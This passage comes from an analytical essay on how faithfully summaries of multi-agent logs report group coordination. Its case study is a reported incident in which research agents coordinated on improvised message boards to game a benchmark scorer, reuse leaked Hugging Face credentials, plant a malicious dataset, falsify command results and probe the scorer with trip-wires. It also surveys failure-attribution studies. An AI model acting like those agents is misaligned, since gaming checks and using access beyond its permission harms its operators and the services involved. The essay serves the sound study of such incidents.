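Their experiment can't show that language models have the same tendency, but the attack provides some suggestive examples. The agents' containers (the isolated software environments they worked in) sometimes crashed and restarted in waves. After one such wave on 9 July, an agent called OUR057A announced that the restarts were periodic and predicted the next one. It was wrong, and other agents soon said so. Another agent, ARC23991NEW, saw two large waves and assumed that a third would follow after a similar interval. It persuaded others to hurry their plans, but no wave came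 when it expected one.

People make similar mistakes. The investigators themselves assumed that the name PHASEONE referred to a stage in a project. To find out how prone models are to such mistakes, researchers could combine the transcripts of agents that never had contact into one log, ask a model to summarise it, and count how often the summary described a shared plan.

### Two accounts of one attack

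The independent investigators and OpenAI describe many of the same events, so comparing their reports shows how much a writer can change without changing the chronology. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials to the board at around 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI gives 09:41. Their times for the malicious dataset's first success and for the first command an agent ran on a Hugging Face server are also within minutes of each other. The reports aren't fully independent, because OpenAI drew on the investigation for its own analysis, and the investigators relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details.

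They also disagree about how many working credentials the agent found. Wijk and colleagues write that it found two, while OpenAI counts 14. This disagreement has nothing to do with storytelling, and someone with the log could settle it.

#### Who acts

In its account of the attack, OpenAI mostly writes about "agents", "an internal-only research agent" or "a separate evaluation workload", without the names that the agents used on the board. Wijk and colleagues include the names, so a reader can follow an agent from one event to the next. For example, 38148c found the credentials on 10 July and devised the malicious dataset the next morning. A reader of OpenAI's account couldn't tell that the same agent did both. The names preserve a connection that the log supports, though they may also make the text read more like a story.

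In its lessons for security, OpenAI switches to writing about "the collective", which it says "successfully completed its objectives". Whether that is true depends on what the objectives were. If the collective wanted a general way past the scorer, it failed. The investigators think an outside process probably stopped many of the agents on 12 July before they could submit their answers. If it wanted solutions to the tasks, the claim has more support, because agents downloaded private benchmark files, including one of 731 MB. But OpenAI doesn't show that these files gave the agents what they needed. The events described elsewhere in the report don't establish the aim or the successful ending that OpenAI attributes to the group.

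#### Where the account starts

OpenAI's narrative starts on 8 May, when an agent in training tried to get internet access through Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Wijk and colleagues concentrate on 7 to 13 July. The starting points differ because their agreement with OpenAI covered only 26 June to 13 July, and excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

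A reader who starts in July may still give PHASEONE10841 too much credit for the idea that directory names could carry messages. In the investigators' account, PHASEONE10841 realises this and other agents join in. But OpenAI found that agents had left notes for each other in May, and that training had reinforced their use of improvised channels.

An account that starts in July also leaves out some people. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to agents using Artifactory as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. These decisions partly explain why agents still had a chance to build a new board in July.

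#### Why it happened

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages between agents. It has some good evidence for the first. There were 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part in the board.

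Wijk and colleagues also begin with impossible tasks, but they put more weight on the agents' false belief about the scorer and willingness to help one another. The two explanations are compatible. OpenAI could examine the training runs, which help explain why the agents were inclined to cheat and communicate. The investigators concentrated on the agents' reasoning during the attack, which helps explain how they acted on that inclination.

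The reports conflict more directly on the motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, whereas the investigators rank that motive below learning about the scorer. Both reports cover the same agents on the same days, so their different scopes don't explain the disagreement. Most of the agents in the investigators' tally seemed to have both motives, and each report made a different one the main theme. The investigators at least published their tally, so readers can see how much support the other motive has.

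#### Whose words appear

OpenAI quotes none of the agents' reasoning from the attack. Wijk and colleagues included over 100 verbatim passages of reasoning in a private version of their report, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed them to publish only 30. They paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets.

The quotations make the agents seem much more like characters, and also let a reader check some claims about what an agent was thinking. But the selection isn't neutral, because analysis agents picked out most of the passages the investigators read. One report quotes the agents heavily and another hardly quotes them at all. This difference is partly due to a limit on publication, so it can't be explained only by how the writers understood the attack.

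### The agents' own stories

The philosopher David Carr replied to Mink and White in *Narrative and the Real World* (1986). He argued that people experience events as a story while living through them, rather than adding the story afterwards. Someone building a house remembers starting it, knows what remains to do and expects to finish, so the action already has a beginning, a middle and an end. He thought the same could be true of a group whose members say "we" and share an account of what they have done and plan to do.

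The agents used the language of a collective before any investigator read their logs, which is the strongest reply to the charge that investigators invented the collective. One agent addressed a question about restarts to the "COLLECTIVE". Another found the board, called it a "huge distributed agent swarm", and considered joining one of its projects. PHASEONE10841 was running short of budget (the amount of reasoning it could still do) when an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived. PHASEONE10841 sent its notes to the newcomer, reasoning that the newcomer could "take over research".

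These ideas also influenced agents' decisions. Wijk and colleagues describe KAM1196A as hesitating before it resolved to "sacrifice" itself. The agent had promised to shut down the program it was supposed to attack, to test whether a modified version would replace it. When KAM1196A tried to delay, another agent told it to honour the commitment, and KAM1196A counted "continuity and fairness" among its reasons to go ahead. An account that left out the promise and the group it was for would omit much of KAM1196A's reasoning.

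However, a summariser can easily overstate how much of this vocabulary there is, because the agents often wrote "we" when they meant only themselves. For example, when EARLY[big] was considering a similar experiment, it wrote that "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance". (An "oracle" here is a source of information about the scorer.) EARLY[big] was using "our chance" for its own chance and "team" for the other agents. A model that took every "we" to mean the board would misreport many private thoughts as group decisions. Some of the collective language in the published report is also the investigators' paraphrase, including a line in which PHASEONE10841 calls the other agents a collective.

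Participants can also be wrong about their own group. In that same passage, PHASEONE10841 concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think it hadn't fully understood that it had inspired them. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the main board, and PHASEONE10841 could see only that messages were appearing. Its idea wasn't absurd, because other agents had begun using a separate board, without its knowledge, about five hours before its first message. But a later reader who can trace which agents had seen which messages is better placed than the main board's founder to explain how that board grew.

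An agent's account of its own past may also be incomplete. When a container restarted, the agent could lose its memory of recent work while its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages it didn't remember sending, so its version of the group's story left out some of its own actions.

Carr's reply therefore supports the claim that many of the agents saw themselves as part of a larger effort and sometimes acted on that belief. A summary that includes this isn't imposing it. Whether the effort was as unified as they thought is a separate question, and their testimony is only part of the evidence.

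### Hindsight and invention

The agents' "trip-wires" show where hindsight stops being harmless. A trip-wire was a script that an agent left running when it submitted its answer. If the scorer then read the agent's flag, the script would send a message about it to the board. Wijk and colleagues traced how the work developed:

- On 9 July, an agent called 49903 proposed the idea. Several agents that were near the end of their budgets tried it. After they had submitted, the scorer set off a few of their trip-wires, which sent simple messages to the board.
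- 49903 decided that its own trip-wire was too likely to make it fail its task, and deleted it minutes before submitting.
- Interest largely faded until PHASEONE[big] read the early reports and assigned other agents to continue the work and recruit volunteers.
- Many attempts on 10 July failed.
- Early on 11 July, URI23816B agreed to try. Other agents sent it suggestions and code, and its trip-wire revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

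"49903's idea led to the discovery of part of the scorer's command" is a narrative sentence, since nobody could have written it on 9 July. It's also a fair summary, because the log supports each link and the sentence doesn't imply that 49903 foresaw the result. It leaves out the failed attempts, which would matter if someone wanted to know how efficient the agents were, but not if they only wanted to know where the idea came from.

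"The board worked steadily for two days to discover the command" gives the work a unity it didn't have. Interest had faded, and one agent revived it. "49903 sacrificed its own chances for the board" is worse, because it gives 49903 a motive that the agent considered and rejected. Either sentence would make a better story, and a summary could cite real log entries to support it.

Later events can show what an earlier event led to, but a claim about what an agent or a group was trying to do needs evidence from before the result, such as a plan, an assignment or a prediction. PHASEONE10841's first message opened the board that the attackers later used, but the agent's reasoning at the time shows only that it wanted help with its own task.

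## Whether machine summaries are faithful to the logs

A reader can open one transcript and refute the claim that agent 49903 sacrificed its chances for the board, because the agent wrote down why it deleted its trip-wire. Omissions are harder to find. If a summary never mentions an agent that objected, a reader who checks it sentence by sentence may find nothing wrong.

### Four ways a summary can fail

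Even a summary of the online shop's ten-line log can fail in four ways. In that log, A proposed switching off the refund test, B approved and C objected.

| Failure | Example | Can a check of each sentence catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The log contradicts the claim | "All three agents approved the change." | Yes. Line 8 contains C's objection. |
| The log doesn't support the claim | "C dropped its objection after the vote." | Yes, if the checker searches the whole log and finds nothing about it. |
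| An omission changes the conclusion | "A and B agreed to switch off the test, and A planned to repair the code the next day." | No. The sentence is true, but it leaves out C's warning that customers were getting the wrong refunds. |
| The claim is true of some agents, but the summary states it of the group | "The team thought the refund test was out of date." | Only if the checker asks how many agents thought so. Line 5 supports it for B alone. |

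The second kind of error becomes harder to catch as the log grows, because checking a claim like "no agent warned a human" requires searching the whole log, while a single line can confirm that B approved.

The fourth kind can pass a check because the log partly supports it. A checker who follows the link from the sentence about the team to line 5 will find an agent that did think the test was out of date. The checker also has to decide whether "the team thought" means what most members believed or what they had agreed.

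Few studies test summaries of logs directly. In the review by Ma and colleagues, about two thirds of the research on language models and software logs is on finding anomalies or sorting log lines into templates, and summarisation shares the remaining third with four other tasks. In the closest tests for multi-agent logs, a model has to say what went wrong, as most incident summaries also do.

### Naming the agent and the step

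*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. All but one of the systems were teams that an algorithm had assembled for a single question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The exception was Magentic-One, whose logs run from 5 to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours working out which agent had caused each failure and at which step. They were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels and settled these by discussion.

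The experts looked for the "decisive error", an action that would have turned failure into success if the agent had got it right. Where a log had several, they chose the earliest, so the rule gives one answer even when a failure needed two agents. In the shop's log, the test would have stayed on if A hadn't proposed the change or if B had refused it. Under the rule, the decisive error is A's, because A acted first. The answer "A and B together caused this" would describe the vote better but score no higher.

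Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o to find the decisive error. It was best at naming the agent when given the whole log at once (53.5% correct) and best at naming the step when shown one step at a time (14.2% correct). Picking a step at random was correct 19% of the time on the short logs and 4% on those from Magentic-One. On the longest logs, with 93 steps or more, all three methods had accuracy close to zero.

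The gap between the two scores comes partly from how they are defined. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that one agent may act many times in a log, so a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. A summary that blames Magentic-One's web-browsing agent could therefore be right about the agent but wrong about which of its actions caused the failure, and could lead someone repairing the system to change the wrong thing.

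Newer methods do better. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on 182 of the Who&When logs. The paper's own method, also called ReCast, runs the log through a language model without generating any text. A small trained network then reads the model's internal activity at each step and scores how likely that step is to be the cause. CHIEF, the strongest of the earlier methods on these logs, uses a language model to build a graph of causes and work backwards from the failure.

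| Method | Right step, short logs | Right step, Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time (2026) | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| CHIEF with DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| ReCast (2026) | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The GPT-4o figures average runs in which the model had the correct answer and runs in which it didn't, so the comparison across years is rough. The improvement is still large, but the best method in the table misses the step in two thirds of the Magentic-One logs, which are the more realistic ones.

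Scores also depend on the test. On a larger benchmark called Who&When Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna found the right step 63.6% of the time and ReCast 91.4%. But a random guess is right about 26% of the time there, so the logs must have far fewer candidate steps than Magentic-One's. ReCast had also trained on other logs from the same benchmark, whereas for the results in the table it had trained on a separate collection. Accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of log, such as the one from the Hugging Face attack, would probably be nearer the lower scores, though the analysis agents in that investigation could also search the log and reread passages.

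A tool that can't reliably name the step that caused a failure may still narrow the search. On one set of logs from the TraceElephant benchmark, ReCast's first choice was right 36% of the time, but the right step was among its top five 78% of the time. A list of five helps someone who will read them all, but it is much less useful to a model that has to write one sentence about the cause.

Methods that look for a particular structure may miss failures that don't fit it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises this possibility for both CHIEF and its own method, which follows errors as they pass from one agent to another. The new method finds the right step more often than CHIEF and stays fairly accurate on long logs, but both methods are worse at naming the agent on some of the longer ones. A summariser told to look for coordination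 could likewise miss the real cause of a failure if it was one agent's mistake.

### Right totals from wrong cases

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models, though unreliable about single cases, gave a roughly correct picture of the whole set, which is more encouraging for summaries of many logs. When they added up the results for Magentic-One, all three GPT-4o methods correctly showed that the web-browsing agent had caused the most failures. Two of the three also got the top two agents right.

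A model's totals can be right even when many of its individual attributions are wrong, because errors can cancel. Suppose agent W caused 60 of 100 failures and agent O caused 40. If the model wrongly blames O for 20 of W's failures and W for 20 of O's, it is wrong in 40 cases but its totals are correct. If it is instead biased against W and blames it for 30 of O's failures, with no errors in the other direction, it reports 90 failures for W and 10 for O. The ranking is still correct, but anyone who relied on the percentages would badly underestimate O's share.

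A statement like "most failures came from web browsing" can therefore be more trustworthy than any of the examples beneath it. Many readers would expect the opposite, since a quoted example feels more solid than a total. This advantage applies only to counts over many separate cases, where errors in some cases can offset errors in others. An explanation of why one group made one decision lacks it because it covers a single case.

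The MAST taxonomy, from 2025, also supports claims about whole sets of logs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that MAST sorts the failures in more than 1,600 multi-agent logs into 14 kinds, and that coordination breakdowns and system design faults do as much harm as the errors of individual models, which is a reason to read agents' records together. But a MAST label applies to a whole run, not to a step. A person and a model could agree that coordination broke down while having different events in mind, so their agreement on the label wouldn't show that a summary described the run accurately.

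### When the experts disagree

A model can also lose marks for an answer that a competent person would accept. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have no single cause. In their example, a team of agents has to answer a user's question. One analyst expects the agents to search the web first and blames the step where they wrote code instead. Another thinks starting with code was reasonable and blames a later step.

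To measure this, they had three experienced engineers mark every step in 289 logs that they thought had helped cause the failure. The experts worked separately. Of the steps that at least one expert marked:

- 16.2% had marks from all three.
- 27.8% had marks from two.
- 56.1% had marks from only one.

Earlier tests made models look worse than they are, according to In and colleagues. The researchers ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model marked them as at fault, and compared that ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One logs, against 0.13 for a random ranking. On the shorter logs from automatically assembled teams, it scored 0.79 against 0.31.

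This shows that the models are far from guessing, but 0.44 isn't a close match. The experts' disagreement may not all come from different points of view. The experts in the Who&When study also disagreed at first but reached a consensus by talking. The experts in the study by In and colleagues never discussed their answers, so some steps that only one expert marked may be ones the other two would have accepted once someone pointed them out, and others may have been marked by mistake.

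The result matters most for summaries that name one turning point. "The project failed when the agents decided to write code" may be one expert's view and not another's. A summary that gives only this view doesn't contradict the log, but it leaves out something a reader would want to know, which is the third kind of failure. A study by In and colleagues found that different models disagree with each other more than repeated runs of one model do, and that combining models from different companies gave better rankings. Asking the same model again is therefore a weak test, because it may make the same choice for the same reason.

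The study also scored the models' explanations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's averaged about 8 out of 10. GPT-5.1 merged the experts' reasons into one version and scored each explanation against it. Replacing GPT-5.1 with two other models left the ranking of the explanations much the same. But the ranking could stay the same even if every score were too high, so the average of 8 is weaker evidence than the comparison with the experts' own choices of step.

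### A summariser and the game of Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a real summary. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and sometimes betray alliances, and wanted to know how its play changed during training.

The main dataset has 900 game records, 36 from each of 25 stages of training, and each record is about 50,000 tokens long. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each record in about 10,000 tokens, then condensed each stage's 36 summaries into one summary of about the same length. Together, the two steps reduced about 1.8 million tokens per stage to about 10,000, a factor of 180. Claude Opus 4.5 then read the stage summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses, including that the model being trained had become more deceptive.

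For comparison, Yan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity as it reads a text into many features. Some features respond to a recognisable kind of content, such as royal titles. The researchers looked for features that became more or less common during training and had a model describe them. They also had a model group related features into hypotheses. For example, it grouped features for "empire", royal titles and mentions of Napoleon into the hypothesis that the agent was adopting an imperial persona.

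Three experts who had helped build the game environment judged whether each hypothesis was helpful, without knowing where it came from. Three language models then tried to pick the later of two short extracts, one from early in training and one from late, with and without the hypothesis. 32 volunteers did the same task with a smaller set of hypotheses.

| Source of the hypotheses | Experts' average rating for helpfulness (0 to 1) | Significantly improved the models' guesses | Improved people's guesses |
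|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | Not in this test |
| Groups of features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |

The experts liked the summariser's hypotheses best, although these did worst in the test with models. People were right about 48% of the time without a hypothesis, which is roughly chance, and 25% of the time with the hypothesis that the agent had become more deceptive. The only summariser hypothesis that helped them was that the agent increasingly turned against Germany.

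The test put the summariser at a disadvantage because each extract had only 250 tokens, about half a percent of a game. An agent that promises peace and attacks three turns later has been deceptive, but an extract that short will usually contain only the promise or only the attack. Royal titles fit easily. Yan and colleagues make a similar point, and they expect longer extracts to help the summariser more than they would help the features. The volunteers gave 277 answers across 18 hypotheses, so each result for people depends on few answers.

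Unlucky samples don't fully explain the failures, because one of the two extracts for each of the summariser's hypotheses came from around a passage that a model had chosen to illustrate it. If a reader can't use a claim even when looking at its supposed evidence, either the claim is too vague or too broad for that evidence, or the model chose the wrong passage. Any of these would be a problem in an incident report that cites one passage for each claim.

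The study shows that experts' approval is poor evidence of a summary's value, though it doesn't show that 11 of the 14 hypotheses were false. The same caution applies to developers' greater confidence during the DiLLS experiment.

The features had another advantage, which is relevant to the fourth kind of failure. Researchers can measure how strongly a feature responds in each game, and these measurements showed the imperial persona rising sharply around the thirteenth stage. A summary such as "The agent became more deceptive" doesn't include such a measurement, so it could describe nearly all of the late games or a striking minority. However, the summariser identified long-term strategies that the features mostly missed, so Yan and colleagues recommend using both.

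### Checking claims about a group

#### Tracing claims to records

The most direct way to check a summary is to trace each claim back to the log. For a claim about a group, the checker first has to work out what the log should contain if the claim is true. If the claim is that the team decided to switch off the test, the checker should look for a proposal, a rule about approval, the agents that approved and any that objected. If the log contains only three agents doing the same thing, the summary is wrong to call it a decision.

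Investigators have tried parts of this, including the second pass in *TerraLingua* and the search for the writers of 100 messages from the Hugging Face board, but neither checked the broadest claims about a group. An ordinary text search can sometimes check a claim. Yan and colleagues noticed that their agent had begun sending duplicate messages, which earned it a small reward, and writing duplicate diary entries, which earned it nothing. They confirmed both by matching text patterns, without relying on a model.

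To find what a summary left out, a checker has to start from the log rather than from the summary's claims, choose some records, and see whether the summary accounts for them. Choosing records at random works badly for rare events. If C objected on 4 nights out of 300, a checker who reads 30 random nights has only about a 35% chance of finding any of the objections. To have a 95% chance, she would have to read 158 nights, more than half the log. Searching for disagreement, refusals and warnings is more efficient, but she will miss any that the search doesn't recognise.

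#### Planting a known truth

Checkers can also write or alter a log so that they know the right answer in advance. Researchers have done this for failures. According to Wang and colleagues, a method called Aegis puts controlled faults into agents' runs and uses the results to train a model to find the responsible agent. Another method, DoVer, starts with a real failure, changes the message or plan that seems to be at fault, and re-runs the rest of the task to see whether the outcome changes.

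The same approach could test claims about groups. Researchers could write a log of 100 agents in which exactly 30 have agreed on a plan, then ask a model to summarise it. A faithful summary would mention that about 30 agents had a plan. Describing it as a plan that "the agents" had would be the fourth kind of error. By varying the number who agree from 0 to 100 in steps, the researchers could find out how many it takes before the model attributes the plan to everyone. They could also give one agent an objection and measure how often summaries omit it.

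An artificial log may be too easy a test, because a planted plan can stand out from the text around it. In and colleagues also doubt that automatic methods such as Aegis can label complex failures reliably. This concern applies less when researchers plant something simple, such as a vote, and check the finished log themselves.

#### Summarising again in other words

A third check is to have the log summarised several times under different instructions. One version could allow only single agents as subjects. Others could describe the agents as a committee, a crowd or a firm. For the shop's log, the results might look like this:

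- **Single agents:** "A proposed switching off the test. B approved and C objected, so the change went through."
- **Committee:** "The motion passed by two votes to one."
- **Crowd:** "One agent went along with A's suggestion, and another resisted."
- **Firm:** "The team cut corners to meet its deadline."

Three of the four summaries include the disagreement, and only the last attributes a motive to the team. A checker should look at the motive first, because it appeared when the vocabulary changed but the log stayed the same. Here, A's reasoning supports attributing that motive only to A.

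Comparing the versions only helps to decide which claims most urgently need checking against the log. A claim that appears in every version could still be wrong, especially if one model wrote them all, and a claim that appears in only one could be correct. For example, a summary that describes the agents as a committee might include votes that are missing from one that describes them as a crowd.

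#### Summarising agents that never met

The last check is to merge the transcripts of agents that never had contact and see whether the summary still describes a group. Runs from the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity exercises would be suitable. Most of the agents in these runs might have tried the same password, but they could not have divided up the work, so a summary that described them as doing so would be wrong.

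Runs of the same model often do similar things at similar points, so the merged log could look quite coordinated. That makes it a good test, because a summariser also has to distinguish similar behaviour from coordination in real logs. Researchers would also need to test the summariser, with the same instructions, on logs from agents that did work together. Otherwise a model that never mentioned coordination would score perfectly.

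Testing a summariser on both sets of logs would show how much to trust its reports of coordination. Suppose it reports coordination in 90% of the logs where it happened and in 20% of those where it didn't. About 82% of those reports will be correct if half of all logs contain coordination, but only about 33% will be if one log in ten does.

The Hugging Face log includes the agents' messages and assignments, so it is clear without a summariser that they coordinated to some extent. How much they coordinated is still an open question. Wijk and colleagues worried that GPT-5.6 Sol exaggerated the coordination. Running Sol on logs from agents that never interacted would show how often it reports coordination that didn't happen.

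## Whether the group explains more than shared training and individual records

A summary could pass all these checks and still attribute to the group something that has another cause. Suppose A, B and C at the online shop each switch off about 1,000 tests. "The team made a habit of switching off tests" is accurate, but it doesn't explain why all three did it. Each agent may have kept finding tests that were out of date. They may all run on a model whose training rewarded quick fixes. Or A may have started it and B and C copied what they read in A's messages, which is the only one of these three explanations in which being on a team mattered.

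### Three explanations and their predictions

The three explanations are separate reasons, shared training, and interaction. The same short description can fit all three, as with the 100 agents that shared a schedule, so telling them apart requires changing the arrangement and seeing what happens.

| Explanation | If messages are blocked | If a coordinator is removed | If different models are mixed |
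|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reasons | Agents go on acting alike | Little changes | Agents with the same evidence still act alike |
| Shared training | Agents go on acting alike | Little changes | Agents on different models act less alike |
| Interaction | Copying and division of labour fall away | Work slows, at least until another agent takes over | Agents still coordinate if they understand each other |

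Blocking messages doesn't fully isolate agents that can see each other's work, since one agent might notice in the code that another has switched off a test. Mixing models is a weak test of whether shared training explains a habit if the models' makers trained them in similar ways. A habit may also depend on both training and messages if training makes agents quick to copy each other.

Interaction alone doesn't show that the group explains more than its members do, because "B copied A" still describes individuals. Removing a coordinator is more informative, because it shows whether another agent takes over the role.

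### Evidence of shared training

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on one unreleased research model, which Wijk and colleagues call HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

These agents often understood messages that seem to lack essential context. The first message on the main board was a request for ideas, written in a handful of abbreviations and including the phrase "no consumer", meaning that nothing else in the program used the output of the bug the agent was supposed to exploit. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents could fill in what was missing because they were the same or similar AIs working on the same or similar tasks. This is evidence that shared training matters, but it also shows how training can support interaction, since the agents still had to receive the messages.

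Agents also seem to have invented some things more than once, including the personal mailbox. At least three agents seem to have found a way to falsify the recorded result of a command before another agent popularized such a method. Two days later, one agent published a way to replace a command entirely, and within half an hour another had developed a different way.

Copies of one model might well come up with the same ideas, but so might different models facing the same problem. Both inventors of the mailbox had found the main list of messages too crowded. Repeated invention is therefore evidence against the idea having come from interaction, but it doesn't show whether shared training or each inventor's own reasons led to it.

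Training may also explain why the agents were so willing to help. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but the investigators' agreement with OpenAI prevented them from pursuing this. The investigators noticed no free-riding, where an agent benefits from others' work while concentrating on its own task. Agents often joined an active project without much thought about whether it would help them. A trained tendency to collaborate could explain why so many agents joined in, but not why they moved from one project to another on a particular morning. The tendency may not be unique to OpenAI's models, because other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

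### Evidence of interaction

The records show some ideas passing from one agent to another. For example, one agent inspected another's mailbox and decided to copy it. The methods for falsifying results allow a better comparison, because several agents made a similar discovery but only one publicised it well. Of the three earlier discoverers, one stopped running about 22 seconds after its success, probably because it had crashed something. The other two don't seem to have posted code that was easy to reuse. GSTX[big] posted such code on the afternoon of 9 July, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had falsified a result.

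If training or separate reasons had produced all 30 cases, GSTX[big]'s post shouldn't have mattered much. The comparison is imperfect because the investigators estimated the times of the discoveries, and they warn that the order could be wrong. But several agents reported reproducing GSTX[big]'s method, and those reports don't depend on the exact times.

The agents also divided up work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. The share was closer to 20% on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July. These figures are uncertain because they compare counts from two ways of identifying an assignment.

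Out of 30 randomly chosen runs, 9 had at some point received work traceable to PHASEONE[big], sometimes through agents that had passed on part of their own assignments. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The sample also doesn't show how much difference PHASEONE[big] made, because many agents were already working on the same projects before it began to organise them. Some of the 9 might have done similar work without being asked.

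The trip-wires and other experiments that agents ran for each other are harder to explain without interaction. An agent that knew of no others would have no reason to risk failing its own task for information that only others could use. Training could make an agent willing to help, but it would still need to know that others existed. The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds, because some volunteers thought they had little chance of passing anyway.

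In one case, an agent agreed to try something that could crash it permanently and promised to report back, but never did. Within about ten minutes, other agents were telling everyone not to repeat the test, and the agents became much more cautious about such attempts. Their training and tasks had not changed in those ten minutes, but they now knew what had happened to the first agent.

The agents influenced each other, so a summary can accurately mention coordination. But the records don't show how much of the attack would have happened without that influence. Nearly all of the 100 agents in the investigators' tally of motives seemed to want information about the scorer, and many might have looked for it on their own.

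### When the coordinators stopped

All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early on 12 July, and activity on the board fell sharply. This is not a clean test of what happens without coordinators, because a large fraction of the other agents also stopped, at around 01:30 UTC. They included many from two batches that OpenAI had started at different times.

All three explanations predict less activity when there are fewer agents. Suppose 500 agents each send two messages an hour. If 300 of them stop, the total falls from 1,000 to 400, even if the remaining 200 behave as before. An investigator would have to find out whether those 200 sent fewer messages each or stopped dividing up work.

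Even that comparison would be hard to interpret. By then the attack had produced little that helped trick the scorer, so the remaining agents had a reason to lose interest, and Hugging Face shut them out the next day. Some coordination continued. On 13 July, an agent called CDA23 was organising work on breaking into OpenAI's own software service and perhaps on what remained of the attack. It also seems to have developed a cryptographic scheme for signing messages, so that agents could check who had sent an instruction. Within two and a half hours of its first key, 18 other agents had posted keys of their own. This suggests that a new coordinator could emerge, but not that CDA23 stepped in because the earlier ones had gone.

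### A guessing game without messages

Experiments can separate causes that can't be told apart in a single log. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a game in which the players have to behave differently from one another to win. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't exchange messages or see each other's guesses, and they don't know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

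Suppose the target is 173. If each of the ten agents starts at 25, the total is 250, which is too high. If they all keep halving the remaining range, they guess 12, 18, 15, 16 and 17, for totals of 120, 180, 150, 160 and 170. They will never reach 173, because ten identical guesses always add to a multiple of ten. They would win if seven agents chose 17 and three chose 18, but nobody can tell them which three should choose 18.

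#### The conditions

In the main experiment, all the agents ran on GPT-4.1, and 200 groups played in each of three conditions:

- **Plain:** Agents received the rules and advice to halve the range.
- **Persona:** Each agent also received a short invented biography, such as that of a Serbian engineer who likes classical music.
- **Persona and others:** Agents received a biography and an instruction to consider what other agents might guess and to adjust their own guess to complement the group's.

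#### The measure

Riedl wanted to know whether the agents' guesses, taken together, contained information that no single agent's guesses did. His method divides the information that two agents, A and B, provide about an outcome into four parts:

> Total information = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, suppose that A and B each guess high or low by tossing separate coins, and the outcome is whether their guesses differ. Neither guess alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together determine it, so the one bit of information they provide is synergistic. If B instead always copies A and the outcome is A's guess, the one bit is redundant.

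Finding synergy does not rule out shared training. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information. But two runs of one language model usually differ, partly because the software picks words with some randomness. Synergy means that the parts have to be considered together, but they need not have interacted. The two coins in the example never influenced each other.

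Riedl used three main scores:

1. For each pair of agents, he measured how much synergistic information their current guesses gave about their next guesses. He took the median over all pairs.
2. He measured how well the group's current error predicted its next error, then subtracted what each agent's guess predicted separately. A positive result means that the group's error carries information beyond the sum of the separate contributions. Redundancy lowers this score, so it can miss synergy that is there.
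3. He measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error, and whether three did better than the best two.

He compared these scores with scores from shuffled data, because small samples can make chance patterns look like information. As a stricter check, he also used a baseline of simulated agents that only halve the range in response to the feedback.

#### The results

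| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Do three agents' guesses help to predict the group's next error? | No (p = 0.97) | No (p = 0.85) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Is there synergy between pairs beyond the feedback-following baseline? | No (p = 0.999) | No (p = 0.90) | Yes (p = 0.025) |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

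The first row suggests that groups in every condition had some collective structure, and that the groups thinking about others had the least. But when Riedl applied a stricter check that accounted for what agents would do by following the feedback independently, only the groups told to think about others still showed synergy. A summariser could easily describe the plain groups' shared swings from too high to too low as a team adjusting its strategy, even though ten agents were separately reacting to the same signal.

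The evidence from the stricter check is fairly fragile. That check sorted guesses into three levels, while the main analysis used two. With three levels and a simpler correction for trends over time, the plain and persona groups passed, but the groups thinking about others failed (p = 0.99). Riedl attributes that failure to sparse data and prefers the stricter baseline, which fits the question better. But the result needs repeating because it depends so much on the choice of correction.

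The second score also has a weakness, since it was significant in only about 3.5% of single games, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The positive finding comes from the pooled games, where the typical score was above zero in all three conditions.

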